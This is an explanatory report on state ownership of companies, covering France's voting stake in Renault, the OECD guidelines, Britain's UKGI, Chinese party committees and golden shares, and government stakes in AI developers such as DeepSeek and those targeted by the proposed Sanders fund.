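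The motion won 60.53% of the votes, short of the two-thirds it needed. De Montgolfier and Vincent think it would probably have failed narrowly even without the purchase. But the purchase may have decided the result, depending on who would otherwise have voted the 14 million shares. If nobody had, the motion would have failed unless turnout was below about 60%. If other investors had voted them all for the board, it would have passed at any turnout below about 90%.

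The government said from the start that it would keep the extra shares only temporarily, and it aimed to resell them by the end of the year. It bought options from Deutsche Bank that guaranteed it at least €76.73 a share, compared with the €89.86 it had paid. To cover the cost of the options, it gave the bank any gain above €93.79. The Volkswagen emissions scandal then pulled Renault's share price down to €74.19 on 7 October, when the first options came due, so the bank paid the government €2.54 for each share they covered.

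But the state took the money and kept the shares, which left it exposed when the options expired. In 2016 a member of the Assemblée nationale valued the shares at about €1 billion. The Agence des participations de l'État sold Renault shares in 2017, about two years later than planned. According to a budget report from the Assemblée nationale, the proceeds helped pay for restructuring the nuclear industry, along with money from sales of Engie and Peugeot shares.

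### The bargain of December 2015

Nissan had reason to want more say. It made 62% of the vehicles the alliance sold in 2014, compared with Renault's 32%, and contributed €1.56 billion of Renault's €2 billion profit. One proposal was for Renault to cut its stake in Nissan below 40%, which would have let Nissan vote its Renault shares. The state would then have held 30 of 115 votes, or 26%. If Nissan's votes had been doubled too, the state would have held 30 of 130, or 23%.

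The parties chose a different compromise, which Renault's board approved on 11 December. It had three parts, according to Renault (2015):

- The state would have double votes from April 2016, but a contract would cap its votes at 17.9%, or up to 20% at meetings with unusually high attendance.
- Nissan's shares in Renault would remain without votes.
- Renault would not interfere in Nissan's governance, including the appointment, dismissal and pay of its directors.

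The cap covers most decisions at ordinary annual meetings. The state can still use all its votes on dividends, its own board representatives, the sale of more than half of Renault's assets, and insider deals that those representatives have not approved. The cap also lifts in exceptional circumstances, such as a takeover bid, a shareholder passing 15%, or a change to the alliance agreement.

The result works rather like a golden share, except that the state's power comes from ordinary shares. The state has modest influence over routine business and, as the Cour des comptes notes, a blocking minority on major decisions.

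Renault gave up a lot to make this possible. Its shares fell on the day of the announcement, and one of its managers admitted, "We've certainly lost a bit", according to a news report carried by Mediapart. Nissan (2015) welcomed an agreement that secured its "operating autonomy". Renault's other shareholders therefore bore part of the cost, although only the state received the power.

### Was the state right to insist?

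Emmanuel Macron, then economy minister, told the Assemblée nationale that the state had been a Renault shareholder since 1945 and was claiming what the law offered to long-term investors. In another exchange there, he said double votes let the state use all its influence in a company over the long term.

De Montgolfier and Vincent make a fuller case, noting that the state had lent Renault about €3 billion during the financial crisis and arguing that its continued presence would help keep the company rooted in France. The state had owned 25.9% of Renault when Nissan took its 15% stake, so a large state holding was nothing new to the Japanese company. They also point out that Nissan lacked votes because of Renault's stake in Nissan, not because of the state's holding.

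The Cour des comptes gives a different account, in which the 1999 alliance deal limited the state's holding in return for Nissan having no effective votes. The two accounts are compatible, since Nissan may have accepted a legal disadvantage partly because it expected the state to show restraint. If so, the state acted legally but broke an understanding that the alliance depended on.

Critics also objected to the method. *French Government vs Renault*, by the investor services firm Deminor, is subtitled "Do as I say, don't do as I do". The government had written a rule to reward long-term shareholders, then defended it using shares it hoped to sell within nine months.

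A deeper objection is that ministers cannot behave like ordinary shareholders. According to Just Auto's *Paris completes Renault share increase as AGM looms*, the agency said it was defending the state's interests as a shareholder but also stressed the "strategic nature" of the stake. Those aims can conflict, which is why the OECD wants governments to separate ownership from their other functions. A former head of the agency goes further in the Institut Montaigne's *L'impossible État actionnaire*, concluding that "state" and "shareholder" are incompatible terms. That seems too sweeping, because the government could have avoided some of the trouble at Renault by telling the board and Nissan of its plans and offering the cap before buying any shares.

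The Cour des comptes found that the state had "compromised" its room for manoeuvre by buying the shares without telling Renault's managers, its board or Nissan. The purchase led to months of negotiation, and the state still had little influence over Renault. It had failed to prepare a successor to the chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, or to cut his pay significantly. It also could not stop Nissan's planned tie-up with Mitsubishi from weakening Renault's position in the alliance.

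Doubling its votes gave the French state no extra weight in the dispute over Ghosn's pay, because pay was among the subjects on which it had agreed to cap its votes. On 29 April 2016, 54.12% of the votes at Renault's annual meeting were against his pay for 2015, according to Renault (2016). The vote was only advisory, and the board at first decided not to follow it. In July, Renault announced a 20% cut in the variable part of his pay.

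### Nissan gets its votes

Nissan gained the right to vote its Renault shares in November 2023, when a new alliance agreement took effect. Each company can now vote a 15% stake in the other, and neither may cast more than 15% of the available votes, according to Renault Group (2023). The 2015 dispute was probably only one reason for the change, since Nissan had outgrown Renault well before then.

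To reach equality, Renault put 28.4% of Nissan into a French trust, on terms it had announced in July (Renault Group, 2023). The trust votes those shares neutrally, with limited exceptions, while Renault keeps the dividends and the proceeds of any sale. Renault's position is similar to that of a foreign owner under an American proxy agreement. After Renault sold some of the shares that December, the trust held 24.63% of Nissan and Renault another 15.79% directly (Renault Group, 2023).

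Nissan's return as a voter dilutes the French state's voting power. Suppose the state has 15% of Renault's shares with double votes, no other shareholder has double votes, and Nissan casts its full 15% of the total vote. The state's 30 votes and the other shareholders' 70 make up the remaining 85%, so the total is about 118 and the state's share is 25.5%, down from 30% when Nissan could not vote. The state could still block a change to the articles on its own whenever turnout was below about 76%.

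## How can state owners be kept at arm's length?

A government can keep its distance from a company it owns by publishing its goals for the company, having a specialist body act as shareholder, and leaving business decisions to a board chosen on merit. This arm's-length ownership makes it harder for ministers to use the company for political favours. The approach suits strategic companies less well, because ministers may need to give them orders in an emergency. A reasonable compromise is to publish a short list of decisions ministers may take and leave the rest to the board.

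### Two ways to be a bad owner

The most widely used guidelines for state-owned companies come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. It first issued them in 2005 and revised them in 2015 and 2024. They are not binding, and the OECD accepts that some governments follow them much more closely than others.

According to the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance* (2024), governments can fail as owners in two opposite ways. Ministers may interfere for political reasons, which leaves nobody clearly responsible when the company does badly. Or they may pay too little attention, which lets managers run the company for their own benefit. Bad managers at a private company risk a takeover or bankruptcy, but state ownership can remove both threats, so somebody in government has to hold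 managers accountable.

Each of the main rules deals with a particular failure.

| Rule | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|
| Publish an ownership policy that explains why the state owns companies and who is responsible for them | Unclear or contradictory goals, which lead to neglect or meddling |
| Give one body the state's rights as owner | Several ministries making conflicting demands |
| Separate the owner from regulators, policymakers and government customers | The state setting the rules of a market in which it competes |
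| Choose directors openly and on merit | Board seats going to political allies |
| Keep ministers out of daily business | Unpredictable intervention and blurred responsibility |
| Pay separately for public-service duties | Hidden subsidies, or a company left to carry the cost |

Separating the owner from the regulator avoids a conflict of interest. If one ministry owned a railway company and also licensed its rivals, it could raise its own dividends by refusing a licence. Separation is harder in defence, where the state is often the only customer. Britain's Ministry of Defence, for example, owns AWE and also buys its nuclear warheads.

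### Who picks the directors, and who instructs them

Under the OECD's rules, the ownership body nominates directors with skills the board lacks. It should remove them only for good cause, and not because an election has changed the government. Ministers, heads of regulatory agencies and their deputies should stay off the board. Civil servants may join if they are qualified and have no serious conflict of interest, but they do not count as independent. The Commerce Department lawyer in U.S. Steel's "independent" seat would therefore not count as independent under these rules.

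The board should appoint and dismiss the chief executive. The state can set broad targets, such as a rate of return or a limit on risk, but it should not decide whom the company hires.

State-appointed directors should serve the company and all its shareholders. If a minister wants the company to pursue a policy goal, the ownership body should tell the whole board, usually through the chair, and keep a record. The OECD doesn't want governments to pass instructions through individual directors, or to get information from them that the state isn't entitled to as a shareholder. These limits protect other investors, but they also deprive a security ministry of early warning.

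The OECD prefers a single ownership body but accepts other structures. France has the Agence des participations de l'État, and Norway manages most of its commercial holdings through one ministry. If ownership stays with several ministries, a central unit can coordinate them. A third option is a state-owned holding company, such as Singapore's Temasek, which puts another board between ministers and the businesses. This helps only if ministers leave the holding company's board alone. The OECD also warns that concentrating so much corporate power in one place can be risky in countries with weak courts or widespread corruption.

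### What changed in 2024

Most of these principles were already in the 2015 edition, published by the OECD (2015). The revision made several of them stricter:

- **Politicians on boards.** The 2015 rule told governments to limit political interference. The 2024 rule bars politicians who can materially influence the company's operating conditions, and requires a waiting period after they leave office.
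- **Changes of objective.** The earlier rule only opposed changing a company's objectives in a non-transparent way. Governments should now do so only after "a fundamental change of mission", a condition that previously appeared in the explanatory notes.
- **Separation of roles.** The rule on keeping ownership apart from regulation now mentions policymaking too.
- **Public policy goals.** These must have a clear link to the company's main business, so a government should not ask its electricity company to rescue an airline.
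- **The chair.** Good practice now calls for an independent chair, as well as one who is not the chief executive.

The ban on politicians depends on the power they hold, not their party. The OECD (2023) had proposed adding eligibility criteria for directors that covered political affiliation when it consulted on the revision.

The largest addition to the guidelines was a chapter on sustainability, which absorbed an older chapter on workers, creditors and other stakeholders (OECD, 2024, preface). The other priorities were fair competition and transparency, according to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2025). The OECD's next report on how governments are applying the guidelines is due in 2029.

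The new edition also says more about when a company counts as state-controlled. A government may control a company without owning most of it, for example if it can appoint the chief executive or veto enough important decisions. Whether a golden share gives control depends on the powers attached to it. The share in BAE Systems almost certainly does not give control, but U.S. Steel is a closer case because the U.S. government's vetoes cover plant closures and investment cuts.

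### How Britain separates owners from ministers

Britain's specialist shareholder, UK Government Investments (UKGI), is a company wholly owned by the Treasury. It works for the departments that own the companies and does not replace them. In March 2026 it represented eight departments as shareholder in 24 organisations, which employed over 126,000 people and managed more than £261 billion of assets, according to UKGI's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026).

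UKGI typically places one of its people on the organisation's board as a non-executive director, supported by a specialist team. It also helps departments find chairs, directors and executives. Its agreements with departments set out what it will do for each. UKGI says it acts "as an agent for ministers", which makes it closer to the OECD's coordinating unit than to a single owner with its own authority.

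The Treasury keeps firm control of UKGI. It appoints the chair, the chief executive and its own representative on the board, approves the other board appointments, and sets the budget and pay framework. Directors from outside government serve up to two three-year terms, each of which can be extended by a year. Either side can end an appointment with three months' notice, which gives directors less protection than the OECD's good-cause rule. The OECD's rules may not fully apply to UKGI, because it advises government and is not an ordinary business. But UKGI is still more independent of the departments it serves than of the Treasury.

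Senior officials from two of those departments also had seats on UKGI's board in 2025–26, but the business department's appointee attended only one of six meetings and the energy department's only one of four. The Treasury's representative, who joined in July 2025, attended all five meetings after that.

UKGI's jobs could also conflict. Besides sitting on the boards of state companies, it advises ministers on takeovers that raise national security concerns, including deals in defence, aerospace and telecoms. It would represent the state's interest in one of those state companies while advising on the deal if a private buyer bid for the company's competitor. Ministers make the final decision, which reduces the problem, but the OECD wants governments to avoid apparent conflicts as well as real ones.

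UKGI also has an incentive to avoid annoying departments and the organisations it oversees, though good oversight sometimes means doing so. It used to get most of its money from the Treasury, but from 2026–27 it expects to recover more than half its costs by charging departments for its services. It judges its performance partly on feedback from those departments and from the chairs and chief executives of the organisations it oversees.

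Too much distance can do as much harm as too little. The state-owned Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers using evidence from Horizon, its faulty accounting software. UKGI is assisting the public inquiry into the scandal. It now gives its directors more training and has strengthened how it escalates problems, handles whistleblowing and oversees litigation. These changes are consistent with the OECD's view that the state should be an active owner. A government can leave a chief executive to run the business and still ask why the company is prosecuting so many of its branch managers.

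### How good is the evidence?

The evidence that these rules improve companies is weaker than their wide acceptance suggests. The OECD supports many of them by appealing to experience. For example, it says that small boards have better strategic discussions and are less likely to approve whatever managers propose, but it does not quantify the benefit. Its 2021 review found that governments had made good progress in adopting the guidelines, but it did not show that the companies became more efficient or better at serving the public as a result.

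Comparing countries would not settle the question either, because a government with an honest and capable civil service is more likely to adopt the rules, and its companies would probably perform better anyway. A stronger test would be to follow companies before and after a change in how the state chose their directors, and compare them with similar companies whose boards stayed the same. Researchers would also need to measure more than profit, because a state shipyard that keeps spare capacity for a war may look inefficient in peacetime.

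UKGI's biggest case is the bank NatWest, formerly Royal Bank of Scotland. The government put about £45.5 billion into the bank in 2008 and 2009 and at one point owned 84.4% of it. UKGI and its predecessor sold the shares gradually, finishing in May 2025. The government received £24.8 billion from the sales and £35 billion in total, including dividends and fees.

That left the government £10.5 billion short, even before counting inflation and the cost of borrowing. But the shortfall is a poor measure of arm's-length ownership, because the government bought the shares to stop a vital bank from collapsing. To judge UKGI's work, one would have to estimate what ministers would have raised by selling at other times.

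UKGI also estimates that it saved departments £21.4 million in outside advisers' fees in 2025–26, when its funding was £26.6 million. This estimate doesn't measure whether the companies made better decisions.

### Which decisions ministers should keep

An independent board is a good defence against favouritism, but it should not make national security decisions. Directors might not see the relevant intelligence, and voters cannot remove them. If a state-owned company wants to sell submarine technology abroad, an elected government should answer for the decision.

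Britain's stake in the satellite company Eutelsat shows how a minister can make the strategic choice and leave the finance to specialists. When Eutelsat set out to raise €1.5 billion, the science and technology secretary publicly chose to invest €163 million and keep the government's 10.9% stake and board seat. UKGI then carried out the transaction.

The OECD recommends that governments disclose the areas and types of decisions on which the state, as owner, may give instructions. At a strategic company, that list could cover the sale of sensitive technology, foreign access to secrets and supplies in an emergency. The board would keep control of everything else, including pay, suppliers and the location of offices. Each instruction should be in writing, name the minister responsible and cite the item on the list that allows it. The legislature should also see each instruction, in a closed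 hearing if the details are secret.

The government should also pay for what it orders a company to do. Suppose a state-owned shipyard has a spare dock that costs £40 million a year to run and earns £25 million. The board wants to close it, but the minister orders the company to keep it for naval emergencies. Under the OECD's approach to public-service duties, the state would pay the net cost of £15 million a year and publish the figure. Paying £25 million would give the shipyard a £10 million subsidy against its competitors, while paying only £5 million would leave it losing £10 million a year because of the order.

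A minister could still misuse this power to save jobs in a marginal constituency, but members of parliament would know the price and could ask why the navy needed the dock.

Lists of commitments tend to grow when governments negotiate them. In the Royal Mail takeover, UKGI helped the business department obtain legally binding promises that went well beyond keeping the headquarters and tax residence in Britain. They covered investment in modernisation, a single price for delivery anywhere in the country, at least two British directors, recognition of the postal unions and net zero emissions by 2040. Most of these may be good policy, but few have much to do with security, and a minister who can give orders on all of them has a say in much of the business.

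Even a short list of reserved powers can fail to limit the state if its wording is vague. An item such as "the national interest" would let a minister order almost anything. France lost its power over Elf because of that wording.

Informal pressure is harder to prevent. At U.S. Steel, a phone call from the commerce secretary was apparently enough to keep a plant supplied. The OECD recommends keeping accurate records of contacts between the state owner and the company, and giving companies a way to report officials who overstep their role. But a company that depends on the government for orders may not dare to complain.

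No list can cover every emergency, so ministers may also need a temporary power to go beyond it. As a safeguard, any order made under that power could lapse after 30 days unless the legislature approved it. The OECD similarly advises that emergency financial support should include a planned review and an exit plan from the start. Without an exit plan, temporary measures can last a long time. Even with a body dedicated to selling the shares, Britain took nearly 17 years to sell its entire stake in NatWest.

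## How do the Chinese state and the Communist Party hold power inside private firms?

The Communist Party has organisations inside many private Chinese firms, but by the end of 2018 very few listed private firms had given them a formal say in business decisions. The state also holds "special management shares" in some internet companies. Each is usually a 1% stake in a Chinese subsidiary and can bring a board seat and power over content. These formal rights are only part of the state's influence, because officials control licences, investigations and much of the available finance. At the AI developer DeepSeek, state investors supplied about 27% of the second funding round in 2026, but the founder controls the partnership that holds the new investors' shares.

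### What a party committee does

A party committee is a Communist Party organisation inside a company. China's Company Law provides for party organisations and requires companies to support their activities. The party's constitution calls for one in any workplace with at least three full party members, so a large private firm will normally have one, whether or not its owner is close to the government. Those members elect the organisation's leaders, but the party organisation above it must approve them.

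The party committee's role depends heavily on who owns the company. In state-owned groups it has long handled management appointments, promotions and party discipline, according to Lin and Milhaupt (2021), in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* Senior executives were all party members, and many also held a party post. SASAC, the agency that acts as shareholder in these groups, has its own party committee and consults party organisations when it appoints, moves and pays the groups' leaders.

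In a private firm, the founder and other shareholders choose the board. The party's constitution gives the party committee a more modest role there, including encouraging the firm to obey the law and leading its trade union. A founder who wants good relations with officials may still listen to the committee, but the committee cannot formally overrule the board unless the company's articles give it that power.

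### Which companies wrote the party into their articles

In 2015 the party told state-owned companies to write its role into their articles of association. The government was bringing more private capital into these companies and wanted to keep its influence. Two years later SASAC published a template with ten clauses.

Lin and Milhaupt studied how all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen responded between 2015 and 2018. About 90% of the state-owned companies adopted at least some of the clauses, although the policy was compulsory for all of them. Almost 6% of the private companies (145) did the same, even though the government had not publicly asked them to.

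The percentages below cover only the companies that changed their articles. The last column converts the private firms' percentages into numbers of companies.

| Clause | Type | State-owned | Private | Private companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a party committee | Symbolic | 99.7% | 98.6% | 143 |
| Follow the party's constitution | Symbolic | 98.9% | 97.2% | 141 |
| Pay for party activities | Symbolic | 90.3% | 80.0% | 116 |
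| Board consults the committee before major decisions | Decisions | 74.4% | 36.6% | 53 |
| Managers consult the committee before major decisions | Decisions | 41.4% | 13.8% | 20 |
| Party can nominate directors and managers | Appointments | 65.9% | 22.8% | 33 |
| Top executives also sit on the committee | Appointments | 58.3% | 25.5% | 37 |
| Set up a party discipline committee | Appointments | 75.8% | 22.1% | 32 |
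| Chair is also party secretary | Appointments | 34.3% | 4.8% | 7 |
| Full-time deputy party secretary | Appointments | 27.4% | 3.4% | 5 |

The clause on setting up a Party committee counts as symbolic because it mostly confirms what already existed. The clauses on decisions and appointments matter more, but few private companies accepted them. Only 53, about 2% of all listed private companies, required their boards to consult the committee.

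A duty to consult is also weaker than a veto. If the board of a private software company wants to sell a subsidiary, such a clause requires it to hear the party committee's view first, but does not by itself prevent the sale. Lin and Milhaupt, however, argue that the most far-reaching clauses effectively rank the party's decision-making rights above the board's. Their argument is more convincing for a state-owned company, where the party can also influence who sits on the board, than for a private one whose founder has most of the votes.

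Political ties help explain which private firms volunteered. About 64% of the adopters had a director or chief executive who had held a fairly senior government or party post, compared with 47% of the other private firms. After allowing for other differences, such a connection raised the chance of adoption by almost 3 percentage points, a large increase given the 6% average. But it had little effect on which clauses a firm chose. Lin and Milhaupt conclude that many private firms were signalling loyalty without giving the party a real role in running the company.

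Officials took the clauses seriously, at least in state-owned companies. Changing a company's articles requires a two-thirds majority, which Tianjin Real Estate Development failed to get in January 2017. SASAC then suspended the votes at companies where the state held less than two-thirds of the shares. Tianjin Real Estate tried again in May and won almost unanimously. Outside investors had some influence, since state-owned companies that also listed their shares in Hong Kong or abroad accepted about one fewer of the ten clauses than similar companies without such listings.

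The study covers what companies wrote in their articles of association, but not what their party committees did. It also ends before December 2019, when the party leadership and the cabinet called on private firms for the first time to set up party committees and carry out party-building. The share of private firms with clauses about the party in their articles may well have risen since then.

Better disclosure would help investors judge how much influence a company's party committee has. In a letter to the US securities regulator, Lin and Milhaupt argued that companies should disclose who holds posts in both the company and its party committee.

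### What a 1% stake buys

Xi Jinping endorsed special management shares in 2013, and in 2015 the government began using them to reduce its holdings in state-owned companies while keeping some influence, according to Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*. In private internet companies, the shares instead expanded the state's role by giving it rights in firms where it had owned nothing.

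An early plan by regulators would have made popular video platforms sell 1% to 10% of their shares to a state-owned enterprise with a say over content, investments and new partnerships, according to Global Voices. In 2016 the media regulator advised state investors to ask for at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content. In May 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, ordered online news providers to adopt the golden-share system, according to *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), a briefing by the corporate data company Sayari.

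The best-documented case is ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok. In April 2021 three state groups, including a fund connected to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), paid 2 million yuan for 1% of its main Chinese subsidiary, Beijing ByteDance Technology, according to a Financial Times report based on the subsidiary's charter and carried by the NZ Herald. That price valued the subsidiary at only 200 million yuan, although it held the licences for the video app Douyin and the news app Toutiao. Such a low valuation suggests that the state investors were paying for influence rather than a share of the profits.

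The stake came with the right to nominate one of the subsidiary's three directors. The state groups chose Wu Shugang, a party official who had run the CAC division that supervised online commentary. His powers fall into two groups:

- **Business.** He votes on strategy, investment plans, mergers, the use of profits, and the choice and pay of the top three executives. The other two directors can outvote him on some of these matters.
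- **Content.** The company needs his approval to appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief, who is in charge of censorship. He can also chair a "content safety committee" or choose its chair.

He can call a board meeting whenever he wants, so the other directors cannot keep a subject off the agenda by not meeting.

The news report describes a right to appoint the editor-in-chief, but the clause it quotes only requires the director's approval. The director can therefore veto candidates, but the company still proposes them. The difference may be small in practice, because a company that needs an editor will look for one the director is likely to accept.

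Much less is known about the terms at other companies.

| Company | State investor | What is known about its rights |
|---|---|---|
| Weibo | The CAC's investment fund | A director, vetoes over important decisions and a say over content |
| Alibaba | An entity under the same fund | One new director |
| Kuaishou | Beijing Radio and Television Station | Not reported |
| Tencent | Under discussion in January 2023 | Not reported |

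The description of Weibo's terms comes from Angela Zhang, a law professor whom Global Finance quoted discussing ByteDance and Weibo's parent Sina together. At Alibaba, the state entity bought 1% of a Guangzhou subsidiary on 4 January 2023. Two people familiar with the purchase said the CAC wanted tighter control over content on the video site Youku and the web browser UCWeb. The new director, Zhou Mo, shares a name with a mid-level CAC official, but the report did not confirm that they are the same person.

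Tencent was negotiating for the shares to go to an investor from its home city, Shenzhen, rather than to the CAC's fund in Beijing. Bilibili, another video company, was pushing for an investor from Shanghai. ECGI lists Tencent among the companies in which the government acquired golden shares in 2023, but does not say who holds them or on what terms. The companies' preferences suggest that they expected a local government to be an easier partner than the national regulator, and that even a company that could not refuse the state a stake might influence the terms.

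### Do the stakes give the state total control?

Some people cite these stakes as proof that the party runs the companies. At a congressional hearing in March 2023, the Republican Dan Crenshaw asked TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, whether the party controlled TikTok. When Chew said no, Crenshaw pointed to the government's golden shares in ByteDance, according to The Wire China (2023).

The state's 1% stake is in a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, not in the parent company that owns TikTok. ByteDance said the subsidiary had no "ownership, visibility or input" in its global operations, and in 2022 it removed "ByteDance" from the subsidiary's name to emphasise the separation. This is a good answer to the claim that the stake itself gives the state control of TikTok. It does not rule out other kinds of influence, since officials could punish ByteDance's huge business in China.

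The scholar Angela Xiao Wu explains the state's stakes in private platforms as part of a bargain over news. Chinese news organisations must be majority state-owned, but private platforms want to carry their articles and videos to attract users. Wu's 2025 essay in the journal *Platforms & Society*, summarised in Berkman Klein Center's *Golden shares in Chinese platforms* (2025), argues that many platforms "conceded certain decision-making powers to the state" to get streams of news data. She treats the state as both a licensor of news and a minority shareholder.

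Wu's account fits most of what is known about the ByteDance stake. The state invested in the subsidiary that holds the content licences, chose a director who had supervised online commentary, and obtained its strongest rights over the editor and the content committee. If it had mainly wanted to run ByteDance, it would have had more reason to seek a majority on the subsidiary's board or a veto at the parent company.

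News licensing does not explain all of the state's rights, however, because a regulator does not need a vote on mergers or executives' pay to check news articles. These rights let the state's director see the subsidiary's plans and argue against them, much as government-appointed directors can elsewhere. The evidence therefore supports a middle view, in which the state has strong formal control over what ByteDance's Chinese platforms publish and a more limited say in the subsidiary's business.

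Wu finds that the stakes have also limited the platforms' ability to profit from global markets. The congressional hearing shows one way this can happen, since even a small state holding gives foreign politicians a reason to distrust the whole group.

### How much do the formal rights add?

Officials had considerable power over private companies before the state took shares in them. They can refuse a licence, open an investigation or steer contracts and loans to a competitor. Lin and Milhaupt argue that weak legal protection gives the party-state extensive informal control even over companies in which it owns no shares, because every firm needs the party's goodwill to grow. On this view, a special management share mostly formalises an existing relationship.

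Personal ties work in a similar way. Nearly half the listed private companies in the study had a director or chief executive who used to be a fairly senior official. These former officials can pass the government's wishes to the company, but they can also help it win favours from the government, so their presence does not by itself show that the state controls the company.

Finance is another source of influence. In *Institutional Investors in China*, Lin and Puchniak describe the party as the architect of the country's institutional investors and say it controls many of them directly or indirectly. A company that needs several rounds of funding may therefore want to please the state long before a state fund buys any of its shares. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, reports that state-backed money is changing how Chinese technology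 companies raise funds.

Even so, the formal rights probably make a difference. If officials dislike how a platform is covering a local protest, threatening its licence would be a drastic response to a few videos, and the platform might doubt the threat. But a state director who can block the appointment of the next editor-in-chief can put steady pressure on the current one, and can hear about changes to the platform before users see them. The rights are most useful for this kind of routine supervision, while the state has much stronger powers for a serious confrontation.

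Both sides have also put effort into the formal terms, which suggests that the terms matter. SASAC negotiated with state-owned companies over the wording of party clauses, and Tencent cared which state body would buy its shares.

The difference a state stake makes is hard to measure because a company may obey an official for several reasons at once. A useful test would compare what a platform removed before and after the state took its stake with what a similar platform without one removed over the same period. Published charters would also help. The ByteDance document is valuable because it separates the matters the state's director can veto from those on which he has one vote in three. No comparable account is public for Alibaba or Tencent.

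### State money in Chinese AI developers

DeepSeek, which is trying to build artificial general intelligence, took its first outside investment in June 2026. It raised about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan ($59 billion), according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, was the largest investor, with about 20 billion yuan of his own money, although earlier reports had suggested that the state's main chip fund would lead the round.

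The state's part in that round was tiny. Company records from July show that a national AI investment fund directly held about 0.28% of DeepSeek, according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). The fund invested 1 billion yuan, essentially all of the 2% that state investors contributed.

In October 2026 the state became a much bigger investor in DeepSeek. The company raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion), about 27% of it from state investors, according to a summary by the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (2026) of a report in The Information. These investors included the phone companies China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two large financial firms. The national AI fund invested another 1 billion yuan.

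State investors' share of DeepSeek is much smaller than their share of the funding round. They contributed about 28.5 billion yuan, and the round valued the company at about 615.5 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). If they paid the same price as the other investors, they bought about 4.6% of the company, and their total is just under 5% with what is left of the July stake.

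They also have little formal control over how those shares vote. The second-round investors hold their shares through a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports that the managing partner is a company 99% owned by Liang. China Mobile put up 7.65% of the partnership's capital, equivalent to about 1.3% of DeepSeek.

Some investors who sought better terms learned that there was no room to negotiate, and DeepSeek gave participants little information about itself. One state-linked investor stayed out because its rules did not allow it to invest through this structure. A government that wanted to control DeepSeek through share ownership would probably not have accepted these terms, although it may not think it needs shares to influence the company.

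Less is documented about other developers. In July 2026 a fund linked to China's national social security fund became a shareholder in Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, according to Bianews (2026), which did not give the size of the stake. On 19 October an industry ministry official said the 60 billion yuan national AI fund had invested in a number of good projects, but did not name them or say how much the fund had spent, according to 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026).

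None of these reports mentions a special management share, a director chosen by the state or a state veto at DeepSeek or Moonshot, and none describes a party committee at either company. Both may well have party committees, since it takes few party members to form a party organisation, but there is no public record of who belongs to them or whether they have any say over research, safety or the release of models.

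ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also develop AI models, so the state has a special stake in a subsidiary of at least two major AI developers. The known purpose of these stakes is to supervise content. At ByteDance, the state director's vote on investment plans could extend to AI spending if the money comes from that subsidiary. But the published terms do not mention training or releasing AI models, and the news reports do not identify which part of the group trains them.

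## What government stakes in AI developers have been proposed?

In 2026, Americans proposed public stakes in AI developers ranging from 5% to 50%. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a public fund to take half the stock of large AI companies and the attached voting rights. OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government 5%, and Donald Trump has said he might take stakes in several developers. Congress has not passed the Sanders bill, and no deal with OpenAI appears to have followed.

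Most of these proposals aim to share AI profits with the public. None gives the government a specific power to stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. But the Sanders bill would give a public commission enough votes to choose the directors who oversee those decisions.

### How the Sanders bill would work

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 18 June as S. 4825. It would impose a one-time tax that companies pay in new shares instead of cash. A company with 1 billion shares would issue another billion to a public fund. Existing investors would keep their shares but own half as much of the company.

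Under the bill, the tax applies to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from certain AI businesses, including data centres, AI chips, advanced robotics and models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate them from its AI work, a deadline that looks very ambitious.

The fund would receive half of every class of shares. If a founder held shares with ten votes each, the fund would get an equal number, so it would have half the votes as well as half the profits.

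In an op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised the public "equal representation" on each board. His bill could go further, because it requires the fund's managers to win as many seats as their votes allow, and some private shareholders never vote. If holders of 80% of the private shares voted, the fund's half of the shares would give it 50 of every 90 votes cast, or 56%. At a company that elects directors by simple majority, that could let the fund choose the whole board.

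A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares. The president would appoint the members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from the House speaker's lists. No more than four members could belong to the same party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would have to publish its votes at least quarterly. By contrast, Trump himself controls the golden share in U.S. Steel.

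The commission's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could put these goals ahead of shareholders' interests, and nobody could sue them for it. This would settle the conflict of loyalties that government-appointed directors usually face. But the bill does not rank the five goals, so a director deciding whether to delay a model for more safety tests would get no guidance on how to weigh public safety against solvency.

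Another clause could make safety decisions harder. It bars the commission from using its votes in a way that coordinates competing companies' conduct. For example, the commission might want three developers to hold back their next models until all three met the same safety standard. A developer could argue that this was illegal coordination, even though each company would find it easier to wait if its rivals waited too.

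### What the bill would cost investors

The fund would also receive a matching share for every share a company issued later, including shares for employees. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion, half of it owned by the fund, raises $10 billion by selling new shares at a fair price. The company is now worth $110 billion and the fund still owns half, so its stake has grown from $50 billion to $55 billion at no cost to the fund. The existing private shareholders lose that $5 billion. AI developers that need huge amounts of capital would therefore have a strong reason to borrow rather than sell shares.

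The $200 million threshold creates a similar problem for smaller companies. Owners would lose half the company if they crossed it, so some would probably hold down their sales or sell the business first.

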